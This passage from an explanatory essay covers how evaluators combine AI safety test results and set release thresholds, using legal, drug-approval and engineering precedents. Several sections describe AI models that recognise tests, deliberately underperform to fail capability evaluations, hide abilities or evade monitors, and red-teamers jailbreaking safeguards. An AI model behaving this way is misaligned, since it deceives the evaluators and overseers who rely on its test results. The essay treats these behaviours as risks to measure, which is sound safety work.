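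Sometimes the evaluator can decide without knowing how the tests are related. If an unsafe model passes each test 20% of the time, it can't pass all three more often than that, so the posterior probability that the model is unsafe is at most 4.8%. Under a 5% threshold, the model could be released.

Dependence can also exaggerate the case against a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If one records a person who merely looks like the defendant, the other probably will too, so the second recording adds little. Two alignment tests that rely on the same faulty grader have the same problem. With a prior probability of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 6 for each failure, two independent failures would raise the probability to 80%. If the second failure only repeats the grader's mistake, the probability should stay at 40%, where the first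 failure put it.

### Confidence in a safety case

The three tests all bear on one question, but a safety case usually depends on many claims that must all be true. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking such arguments, includes ways to calculate how much confidence to place in them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a published template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

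In Assurance 2.0, the argument forms a tree, with the main conclusion at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and leaf claims at the bottom that rest directly on evidence. Most steps also have a side-claim, which states a condition the step depends on. For instance, a successful emergency drill supports a claim about real emergencies only if staff would follow the same procedure in both.

Reviewers check the logic of the argument before they assign probabilities. They look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if upheld. Until they resolve a defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, and a probability for any of them is meaningless. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticise the cyber template because it supports its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence, but without an argument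 for why that evidence is enough.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of the case. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had three leaf claims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

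For illustration, they gave these three leaf claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 given the evidence. Each leaf claim also had a side-claim, and one more side-claim covered the step that joined the three, which made seven numbers to combine.

The product method multiplies all seven. The sum of doubts method starts from the doubt about each component, which is 1 minus the confidence in it, and subtracts the total from 1:

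confidence ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts)

The product method gave a confidence of about 0.2. The other method gave 0 because the doubts added up to more than 1. Much of the reduction in confidence came from the side-claims. With the three leaf probabilities alone, the product method would have given 0.43 and the other method 0.3.

The two methods give nearly the same result when confidence is high. For overall confidence to reach 95%, confidence in each of the seven components must be about 99.3% under either method. If it were 95% for each, overall confidence would be only 70% by the product method and 65% by the sum of doubts. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment, and the fragment is a small part of a full safety case. With 100 components, each would have to reach about 99.95% for overall confidence to be 95%.

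The sum of doubts gives a lower bound on the chance that all the claims are true. This bound holds however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. It is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence as an assumption and say that the formula is exact when the doubts are independent. For two claims with a 10% doubt about each, the chance that both are true is 80% if the doubts are mutually exclusive, 81% if they are independent and 90% if the claims can only fail together. The sum of doubts gives 80% in all three cases. It is a safe choice for an evaluator who doesn't know how the claims are related, but it may be too pessimistic.

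Multiplying probabilities as if the results were independent makes a model look safer than the evidence warrants if unsafe models that pass one test tend to pass the others. In a safety case whose claims tend to be true or false together, multiplying has the opposite effect and makes the case look weaker than it is.

### Why a more thorough argument can score lower

Under both methods, adding a claim lowers the score unless the claim is certain. Suppose a safety case has five independent claims at 99% each, for a total of 95%. A reviewer points out that it also assumes the testers had tools as good as an attacker's. Adding this as a sixth claim, at 90%, lowers the total to 86%. The system is no more dangerous than before, but the first version treated this doubt as zero. A developer could therefore raise its score by leaving its assumptions unstated.

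Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to adjust the result by hand, for example to reward an argument that proceeds in small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues think expert judgement has a role here but warn that ad hoc adjustments make assessments harder to reproduce and compare.

A low score is also easy to misread. If the claims together guarantee that a system is safe, the chance that they are all true is a minimum for the chance that it is safe, because the system may be safe even if some of them are false. The developer in the example might take nine days to shut the system down without any attacker exploiting the delay. A confidence of 0.2 in a safety case therefore means that the chance that the system is unsafe is at most 80%, not that it is 80%. An evaluator who compared the 80% with a release threshold would be treating an upper limit as an estimate.

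Bloomfield and Rushby, the creators of Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend either method for general use, because the calculated confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly reflects the structure of the argument (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). They now choose a formula for each step according to how its claims are related. The table uses their example of three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

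| How the claims are related | Formula | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of 0.9, 0.89 and 0.95, the last two being conditional on earlier claims | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the same conclusion, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 0.9 |
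| Each supports the same conclusion independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, depending on how the results are related. Misjudging that relationship can affect the combined probability far more than misjudging one of the inputs by a few points.

The averaging formula can overstate how safe a widely used AI model is. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby assume 90% confidence that a system handles one hazard, 95% for a second and 80% for the remaining cases. They weight these figures by each category's share of the risk (60%, 30% and 10%) and get 90.5%. This average makes sense if only one of these situations will arise, but a model with millions of users will probably meet all of them. If the three are independent, the chance that it handles them all is only 68%.

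Bloomfield and Rushby also revisited the seven-day shutdown. Barrett and colleagues had worried that the three leaf claims weren't independent, since they might all depend on the same staff and budget. But each claim describes what happens once the previous step has succeeded. If the estimates are conditional in the same way, their product is exact, whatever the steps have in common. The product is about 22%, leaving out the side-claim that joins them. With those inputs, the developer would be unlikely to meet its deadline, so the low score here is not an artefact of the method.

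### Independent arguments and Bayesian networks

A second argument for the same conclusion can greatly raise confidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95% confident, and analyzing the code without running it makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

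Independence matters more when each argument is weak. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together if they were independent. Depending on how much they overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by their confidence that the arguments are diverse. If that is 90%, the total falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh. If the arguments overlap completely, the engineers still have that 95%, so their overall confidence, counting both possibilities, should be about 99%.

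A developer might combine an argument that its model lacks a dangerous ability with an argument that monitoring would catch any attempt to use it. If the developer is 90% confident in each argument and the two are independent, it can be 99% confident that at least one holds. But a model that can hide an ability from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors. The more likely the arguments are to fail together, the less the second adds to the first.

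Bayesian networks can represent such shared causes. A network is a diagram whose arrows show which items influence which, with a table of probabilities for each item. For the three tests above, the items would be whether the model is unsafe, whether it recognises tests and how it did on each test, with arrows from the first two to each result. Once the network takes recognition into account, the results are independent again, and software can calculate the probability that the model is unsafe. The evaluator can change the 10% chance of recognition to see how that probability changes, or add evidence about recognition, such as remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning.

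The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a network that Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built for the Sally Clark case. The network allows for the cause of the first death having affected the cause of the second. The evidence at trial, such as signs of bruising, raised the probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%. At the appeal, new evidence that the first child had a disease cut it to less than 0.5%. In a network, one finding can reverse the effect of several others if it changes the best explanation for all of them.

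Networks can also show which part of a testing procedure is weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby built one for ordinary software, using invented numbers. In their network, a faulty program passed its tests 33% of the time, partly because the procedure for deciding whether an output was correct was unreliable. When they required a specification that was easy to test against, the figure fell to 13%. In AI evaluations, graders decide whether an output is correct, and they can also be unreliable.

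*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses Bayesian networks to combine estimates of AI risk. It describes fault trees, which break an accident down into possible causes, as clearer but worse at handling causes that several events share. It therefore uses small fault trees for the details within a larger Bayesian network.

A Bayesian network requires many more probabilities. An item with five yes-or-no influences needs a separate probability for each of their 32 combinations, and there may be no data for most of them. Software can't derive the network from a safety case, because the safety case doesn't record how its claims depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for the steps where dependence is complicated, and they consider the relationships more important than the exact numbers.

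Combining different kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores and findings about a model's internal activity, is harder still. Kaur suggests working out an evidential ceiling for each kind, as for a clean benchmark result. Evaluators could then show that a safety case was unsound if it claimed more confidence than its evidence could jointly support. But Kaur has not worked out how to combine ceilings for different kinds of evidence, and doubts that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

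### The conjunction problem in law

Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about a similar fall in confidence. Suppose a plaintiff in a civil case must prove two independent claims, the standard of proof is a probability above 0.5, and the evidence gives each claim a probability of 0.7. The probability that both claims are true is only 0.49, which is below the standard, but common law systems arguably treat the whole case as proved once each claim is. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this in 1977 as an objection to using probability in court, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies.

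The statistician Philip Dawid proposed measuring the strength of evidence by likelihood ratios. Two independent testimonies can then give more support together than either does separately, even though the probability that both claims are true is lower than the probability of each. Rafal Urbaniak showed that the combined support can also be lower than the support for one of the claims. For example, if each claim starts at even odds and the ratios are 10 and 1.5, the ratio for the two together is 3.6. A likelihood ratio also measures only how much the evidence changes a probability, while a release decision depends on the resulting probability.

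Edward Cheng replies that courts should compare the plaintiff's story with each specific alternative. The plaintiff's story, that both claims are true, has a probability of 0.49. That makes it more probable than each alternative, since the probability is 0.21 that only the first claim is true, 0.21 that only the second is true, and 0.09 that neither is. Urbaniak objects that this result depends on splitting the defence's position into separate alternatives, which together have a probability of 0.51.

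Cheng's approach would be a poor guide to release, whatever its merits in court. If both claims had to be true for a model to be safe, "safe" would be more probable than each specific way of being unsafe, even though the total chance that the model was unsafe could be as high as 51%. An evaluator has to add those possibilities together because the public would suffer the harm whichever claim was false. For the same reason, it isn't enough for each claim in a safety case to meet its own standard. If seven independent claims each had a 95% chance of being true, there would be a 30% chance that at least one was false.

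The third reply is to assess the whole story in light of all the evidence, without first giving each part a separate probability. Critics of using probability in court favour this approach, but defenders can use it too. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, points out that probability theory doesn't require people to assess evidence item by item, so they can judge dependent items jointly or in groups. An evaluator could estimate how often an unsafe model would pass all three tests in the earlier example and use that figure, 0.101, instead of multiplying 0.2 by itself. This avoids wrongly treating the tests as independent, but it doesn't make a story with many uncertain parts more probable.

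### A review that withheld the numbers

In 2026 a team of outside reviewers tried to weigh the evidence in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its deployment and being able to use them, to cause such harm. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model did not have enough of either.

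*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for each claim, two of the six reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio would express the answer as a number, but the reviewers gave no numbers in the main text because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Another reason was that the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use, rather than about the probabilities.

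They used five verbal grades instead: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. No claim about the test results got the top grade.

| Claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
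| A model that fails the situational awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence was better for the test results than for the conclusions DeepMind drew from them. A model could fail a stealth test because it was bad at planning, but might do better in real use with more tools. It might also get situational awareness from information that users or other software supplied. In the stealth grades, as in the conjunction problem, two moderately supported steps lead to a weakly supported conclusion.

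In DeepMind's argument, the model was safe if it lacked either ability, so the two sets of tests were meant to back each other up. An evaluator who was 80% confident that the model lacked each ability would be 96% confident that it lacked at least one, if the two conclusions were independent. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests could have failed both sets, and the reviewers found nothing in the safety case to rule this out. They also questioned whether severe harm required both abilities. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth.

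Verbal grades also have problems, because readers can interpret the same word differently and there is no rule for combining two "moderate" grades with a "weak" one. Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples of the dangers of both words and numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

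The reviewers who did the weighing said its outputs "were not directly useful", but they valued the process because it made them examine the evidence from several angles. They recommend it to other reviewers who have the time. A year earlier, Barrett and colleagues had similarly found that numerical confidence estimates were hard to justify but that producing them was good for the safety case.

Any method of combining test results needs to account for how many of the tests are distinct. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them essentially measured whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. After reading the tests closely, the reviewers concluded that there were about three distinct tests. If each independent failure had halved the odds that the model had the ability, 11 failures would have cut those odds by a factor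 of about 2,000, while three would have cut them by a factor of eight.

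## Setting the probability threshold for release

Evaluators can use the combined probability to decide on release only after someone has set how much risk is acceptable. The most direct way to choose a release threshold is to compare the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from holding back a safe one. The loss ratio, L, is the first harm divided by the second.

Let p be the posterior probability that the model is unsafe, and count the cost of needlessly holding back a safe model as 1. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of p × L, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − p. Release is the better choice when p × L is no greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

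release if p ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

Let L be the number of times worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% when L is 9, to 5% when L is 19 and to just under 1% when L is 100. Anyone who picks a 5% threshold is therefore implicitly treating an unsafe release as 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout on his paper, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a jury should convict if the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the required probability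 of guilt is 90%. The jury may therefore convict when the probability of innocence is below 10%, which is the release rule with L equal to 9.

Kaplan also asked why courts don't tell jurors to convict above a set probability, such as 99.5%. One reason was that the instruction would openly accept wrongful convictions, up to one in 200. Another was that the right figure depends on the crime and even on the defendant. Both points apply to AI. A company that published a 1% threshold would be admitting that it might occasionally release an unsafe model, and a threshold that suits a minor update may be much too loose for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

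L does not necessarily rise with a model's abilities, because the costs of wrongly releasing the model and wrongly withholding it can rise together. A model that is better at finding software flaws is more dangerous in an attacker's hands and more useful in a defender's. If both costs double, the threshold stays the same. The handout raises a similar doubt about trials, since a wrongful conviction for murder is worse than one for theft, but so is a wrongful acquittal.

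According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a threshold also doesn't fix how many mistakes of each kind will happen. Under a 1% rule, at most 1% of released models should be unsafe, and the share will be much lower if most were well under the limit. Suppose a company holds back ten models that each have a 2% chance of being unsafe. Almost certainly, at least nine were safe. The rule can still be right, because one unsafe release would have been as bad as a hundred needless delays. A 50% threshold would give the fewest mistakes in total, but it would treat them all as equally bad.

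### How much evidence a threshold demands

Kaur turns the rule into a target for testing by requiring the likelihood ratio of the evidence to be at most 1/(L × prior odds). If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, a clean result must cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If the harm is rare, that takes thousands of clean prompts. The table shows the factor for other starting points.

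| Loss ratio | Release threshold | Factor needed from a 50% prior | Factor needed from a 10% prior | Factor needed from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 | 1.1 | none |
| 100 | 0.99% | 100 | 11 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 111 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,111 | 101 |

Multiplying the prior odds by ten has the same effect as multiplying the loss ratio L by ten, but the prior attracts less attention. People will argue about the loss ratio because it is plainly a value judgement, while the prior looks like a technical input. Yet a developer that starts from a prior of 1% instead of 50% needs almost no evidence to satisfy a loss ratio of 100. Kaur's template for reporting test results includes both numbers, which seems the minimum a report should give.

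Repeating a test can't always provide enough evidence to justify release. If an unsafe model has probability s of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, the likelihood ratio of a clean result can never fall below s. Clean results can therefore justify release only if the loss ratio L multiplied by the prior odds that the model is unsafe is at most 1/s. When s is 10%, L can be at most 10 if the prior odds are even, and at most 90 if the prior probability that the model is unsafe is 10%. At higher loss ratios, the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

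### When the worst loss has no agreed value

An unsafe model could do anything from embarrassing its maker to killing a great many people, so the L in the formula is an average over those outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is if the model is unsafe.

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model has a 90% chance of doing 10 times as much harm as a needless delay, a 9.9% chance of doing 1,000 times as much, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does 10 million times as much. The average harm is about 10,100 times that of a delay, and the catastrophe accounts for 99% of it. An evaluator who thinks the catastrophe would do only 100,000 times as much harm as a delay gets an average of 208. The first estimate implies releasing the model only if the probability that it is unsafe is below about 0.01%, while the second raises that threshold to 0.48%. The second evaluator would therefore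 accept nearly 50 times as much risk, even though the two disagree only about the harm from an outcome with a 0.1% chance.

Evaluators can't set a usable threshold by treating the worst outcome as infinitely bad. The threshold would be zero, and since no evidence brings the probability down to zero, no company could ever release a model. The same reasoning would also forbid withholding any model with a slight chance of preventing such an outcome.

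A more practical approach is to rearrange the formula and report the highest loss ratio at which release would be justified, which is (1 − p)/p. In the earlier example of a model that passed three tests, the probability that it was unsafe was 0.2% if the tests were independent and 2.5% if an unsafe model had a 10% chance of recognising all of them. Release is justified for loss ratios up to about 500 in the first case and about 39 in the second. A board whose members put L anywhere between 200 and 10,000 could then agree to hold the model back in the second case. In the first case they would still disagree, but they would know that the disagreement was over whether L is above about 500.

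The definition of "unsafe" also has to match the loss used to set the threshold. One of OpenAI's two frameworks sets the line at $1 billion of damage, and the other at hundreds of billions. If a needless delay cost $500 million, damage of $1 billion would give a loss ratio of 2 and a threshold of 33%. Damage of $200 billion would give a ratio of 400 and a threshold of 0.25%. An evaluator who compared a probability based on one framework's definition with a threshold based on the other's would get a meaningless answer.

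### More than two options

One of the objections in the MIT OpenCourseWare handout is that courts often can't choose the best available remedy. A judge can't find someone partly liable in proportion to the probability that they did it. Developers have more freedom, and the formula extends easily to more than two options. Suppose the costs are as follows, again in units of one needless delay:

| Option | Cost if the model is unsafe | Cost if the model is safe |
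|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 10 | 0.3 |
| Withhold | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Full release is best if the probability that the model is unsafe is below about 0.33%. Restricted release is best between 0.33% and 6.5%, and above 6.5% the company should withhold the model.

When the only choices were full release and withholding, the threshold was about 1%. Adding restricted access as a third option changes decisions on both sides of that threshold. Some people can now use a model at 5%, which would have been withheld. Access should also be restricted for a model at 0.5%, which would have been fully released, because the restriction removes most of the danger for 30% of the loss from a delay.

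A further test is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and a test is available that 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones pass. Without the test, the best choice is restricted release, with an expected loss of about 0.79. With the test, the company would withhold the model if it fails and release it with restrictions if it passes, which reduces the expected loss to 0.40. The test is worth running if the loss from waiting is less than about 0.38.

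The same test is worth about 0.05 for a model with only a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. It is worth nothing for a model with a 50% chance, because a pass would only lower that to 10% and the company would still withhold the model.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it has published, because other people will have copies. Suppose monitoring would let a company shut down an unsafe hosted model in time to prevent 90% of the expected damage. A loss ratio of 100 for published weights would then be 10 for the hosted version, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 9%. This is a strong argument for starting with hosted access, but it depends on monitoring that a deceptive model might evade.

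Delay is usually reversible. If the company will reconsider in a month, a mistaken delay loses a month of use instead of a year, which makes the loss ratio about twelve times as high. But a company could repeat this argument every month and never release anything, so each delay needs its own justification. The best one is that new evidence will arrive before the next decision.

The risk of irreversible harm also accumulates over many releases. If a company releases 20 models that each have an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 18%. That may be acceptable when society can recover from the damage, since L already accounts for it. It is harder to accept if one failure would rule out any later benefits. To keep the total chance near 1% across 20 releases, each model's chance of being unsafe would have to be about 0.05%. The handout includes a related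 objection to Kaplan, that a rule that looks sensible for one case may look worse once a court applies it repeatedly.

### Drug approval as a precedent

Drug regulators face the same two mistakes, and statisticians have worked out in detail what the costs imply. The usual standard in the United States is that a useless drug may have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what that figure should be if the aim were to do the least expected harm to patients. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.)

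They used US health statistics to estimate the harm of each wrong decision, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07, the average harm from medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug at the severity of the disease, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed a 50% chance that a drug worked. They also counted harm during the trial, both to patients who take a useless drug and to everyone who has to wait for a good one.

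*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimated that the FDA's single standard for error rates was too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard. The standard was too lax for prostate cancer, where the best rate was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

These error rates measure the chance that a useless drug gets approved, while a release threshold limits the chance that an approved drug is useless. Putting the 2015 costs into the formula 1/(1 + L) gives the corresponding release thresholds.

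| Disease | Severity | Loss ratio | Highest acceptable chance that the drug is useless | Best error rate (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 88% | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 63% | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 42% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 42% | 1.2% |

The 91% figure makes sense because a useless drug does a dying patient little extra harm, while withholding a good drug could deny the patient a great deal of benefit. The method therefore leads to caution about AI only to the extent that people think an unsafe release is much worse than a delay.

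Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards to find what a regulator must believe about the harms of wrong decisions if its standard is right. A conventional trial with a 2.5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a good drug would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. None of the 25 major causes of death they studied is that mild, and only one is that rare. Outsiders could make a similar calculation for AI companies that published their probabilities. A company that released a model at 5% would show that it put L at 19 or lower.

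The comparison is imperfect. Health statistics give a rough but usable estimate of the harm each disease causes, and nothing similar exists for AI catastrophes. The patients who might suffer from a bad drug are also the ones who might benefit from a good one, whereas an AI-assisted attack could kill people who had never used the model. The calculation also assumed that a drug either works to a fixed degree or doesn't work at all.

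The FDA has since moved closer to this way of thinking. In January 2026 it issued FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies. As Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains, a company may define success as a high enough posterior probability that a drug's effect exceeds some useful amount:

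Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the effect, a is the smallest effect that would matter to patients, and c is the required probability. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the draft also allows criteria that weigh the seriousness of the disease and the consequences of a regulatory mistake.

In return, the FDA wants companies to fix the prior and the threshold in advance, search for all the relevant earlier data, including unfavourable studies, and show how often the rule would go wrong under a range of assumptions. AI evaluators could adopt these safeguards before anyone agrees on the value of L. The FDA also lets companies choose c so that the trial still meets the traditional 2.5% error rate. Ji cites the statistician Frank Harrell's complaint that this mixes up two questions, since the decision depends on how likely the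 drug is to work, not on how often a useless one would pass.

### Starting from a tolerable frequency of harm

Engineers who build dangerous things usually start with a limit on how often a given disaster may happen, then design the system to stay within it. The table gives some of the best-known limits, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American and European aviation regulators, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

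| Field | Event | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Serious damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US nuclear power | Large early release of radiation | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Civil aviation | Any one type of system failure that could destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| British workplaces | Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
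| British workplaces | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |

Regulators got the aviation figure by dividing an acceptable accident rate among the possible types of failure. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 types of catastrophic failure, so they limited each type to one in a billion per flight hour.

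The British limits work differently. An employer whose risk is between the limit and about one in a million per year must still keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive has also suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 per year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* happens to use nearly the same number of deaths.

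Evaluators can convert a tolerable frequency into a release threshold by dividing it by the chance per year that an unsafe model would cause the event, assuming that a safe model never would. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance per year of causing an accident with 50 deaths, the British limit allows at most a 0.2% probability that the model is unsafe, which corresponds to a loss ratio of about 500. If ten such models are in use and share the limit equally, the threshold for each is 0.02%.

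Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. On the same assumption, that limit would give a threshold of one in a million. An evaluator who started from a 10% prior would need evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of more than 100,000, which is far more than any of the tests described so far could provide.

Choosing a tolerable frequency lets evaluators avoid putting an explicit price on a catastrophe, but the limit they choose still implies one. The method also ignores what people lose by waiting, except where a rule like the British one takes costs into account. Its main advantage is that the public already accepts such limits for reactors and aircraft. But these have parts with known failure rates, and nobody has comparable data for language models.

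That lack of data shaped the best-known proposal for AI. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability, because risk is what people care about. But risk is harder to measure, so they recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates became more reliable.

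Companies still mostly rely on capability thresholds that aren't tied to a stated level of risk. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed "determining risk acceptance" among the field's unsolved problems. There have been some attempts to connect capability thresholds to levels of risk, and the most concrete concerns safeguards against misuse.

### Turning safeguard tests into a threshold

AISI and several partners wrote an example safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people do serious harm. As AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes, the developer first asks red-teamers to get past each component of the safeguards, records how much effort it takes, and combines the results into one estimate. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", along with assumptions about who might misuse the assistant and test results on its abilities.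 The model estimates how many attackers the extra effort would deter and how much risk remains. The developer then compares the remaining risk with a threshold it set beforehand.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year would try to use the assistant for an attack, and that without safeguards each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding because of its help. That makes 0.1 extra attacks a year. If the developer will tolerate at most 0.01, the safeguards must deter at least 90% of these people. If 30% of them would keep trying for ten hours but only 8% for forty, safeguards that take ten hours to beat would leave 0.03 extra attacks a year, and safeguards that take forty hours would leave 0.008. The developer can therefore set the threshold as a minimum number of hours needed to beat the safeguards, which red-teamers can measure.

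The developer keeps measuring after release, for example by paying outsiders to report new jailbreaks. If someone finds a method that takes ten hours, the estimated risk rises to three times the limit, and under the terms of the release decision the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access.

The weak point is the assumption about how long attackers persist. Red-teamers can measure how long they take to break the safeguards, but not how long people who want to cause a massacre would keep trying. If 16% of attackers, rather than 8%, would persist for forty hours, the model would be over the limit even though every measurement was correct. Still, critics can ask where the 8% came from, which is hard to do with a claim that the safeguards are "robust".

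### Comparing an estimate with a limit

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for safety cases, including one for accepting a risk because it is below a threshold. In the paper's example, the estimated risk is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. Those two numbers aren't enough to conclude that the system passes.

If the 0.18 is a failure rate, whether the system passes depends on the number of trials behind it. With 9 failures in 50 trials, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.29, which is over the limit. With 90 failures in 500 trials, the bound is about 0.21, which is well under the limit, so the system passes.

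If the release threshold defines "unsafe" as a true failure rate above 0.25, the evaluator can calculate the probability that a system is unsafe. Assuming that every failure rate was equally likely before the trials, that probability is about 15% after 9 failures in 50 trials and about 1 in 10,000 after 90 in 500. With a loss ratio of 100, the evaluator should hold back the first system and release the second. A complete rule therefore needs both a limit on the risk and a limit on the probability of exceeding it. The FDA's formula includes both, as a and c.

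The European Union deals with this problem by requiring a safety margin. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets no limit on risk, so each company must define its own criteria for every systemic risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability, and explain why they are suitable. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. A company may go ahead only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

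When a company applies its criteria, it must leave a margin for error that allows for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out what the model could do, and safeguards that attackers bypass. Considering these sources of error is better than relying on a confidence interval, because sampling error is often the smallest uncertainty. For example, better supporting software, not sampling error, caused the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking success.

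But the code lets each company choose the size of the margin, requiring only that it be appropriate. Two companies with the same evidence and tiers could choose different margins and reach opposite decisions while both complying with the code. A required probability of staying below the limit would make the margins comparable, but only if the companies also explained how they estimated it.

### Who chooses the number and who has to prove it

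Evaluators are the right people to estimate how likely a model is to be unsafe, but they have no special authority to decide how bad an unsafe release would be compared with a delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo make a similar point about drugs, where a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a company whose shareholders would pay for lawsuits.

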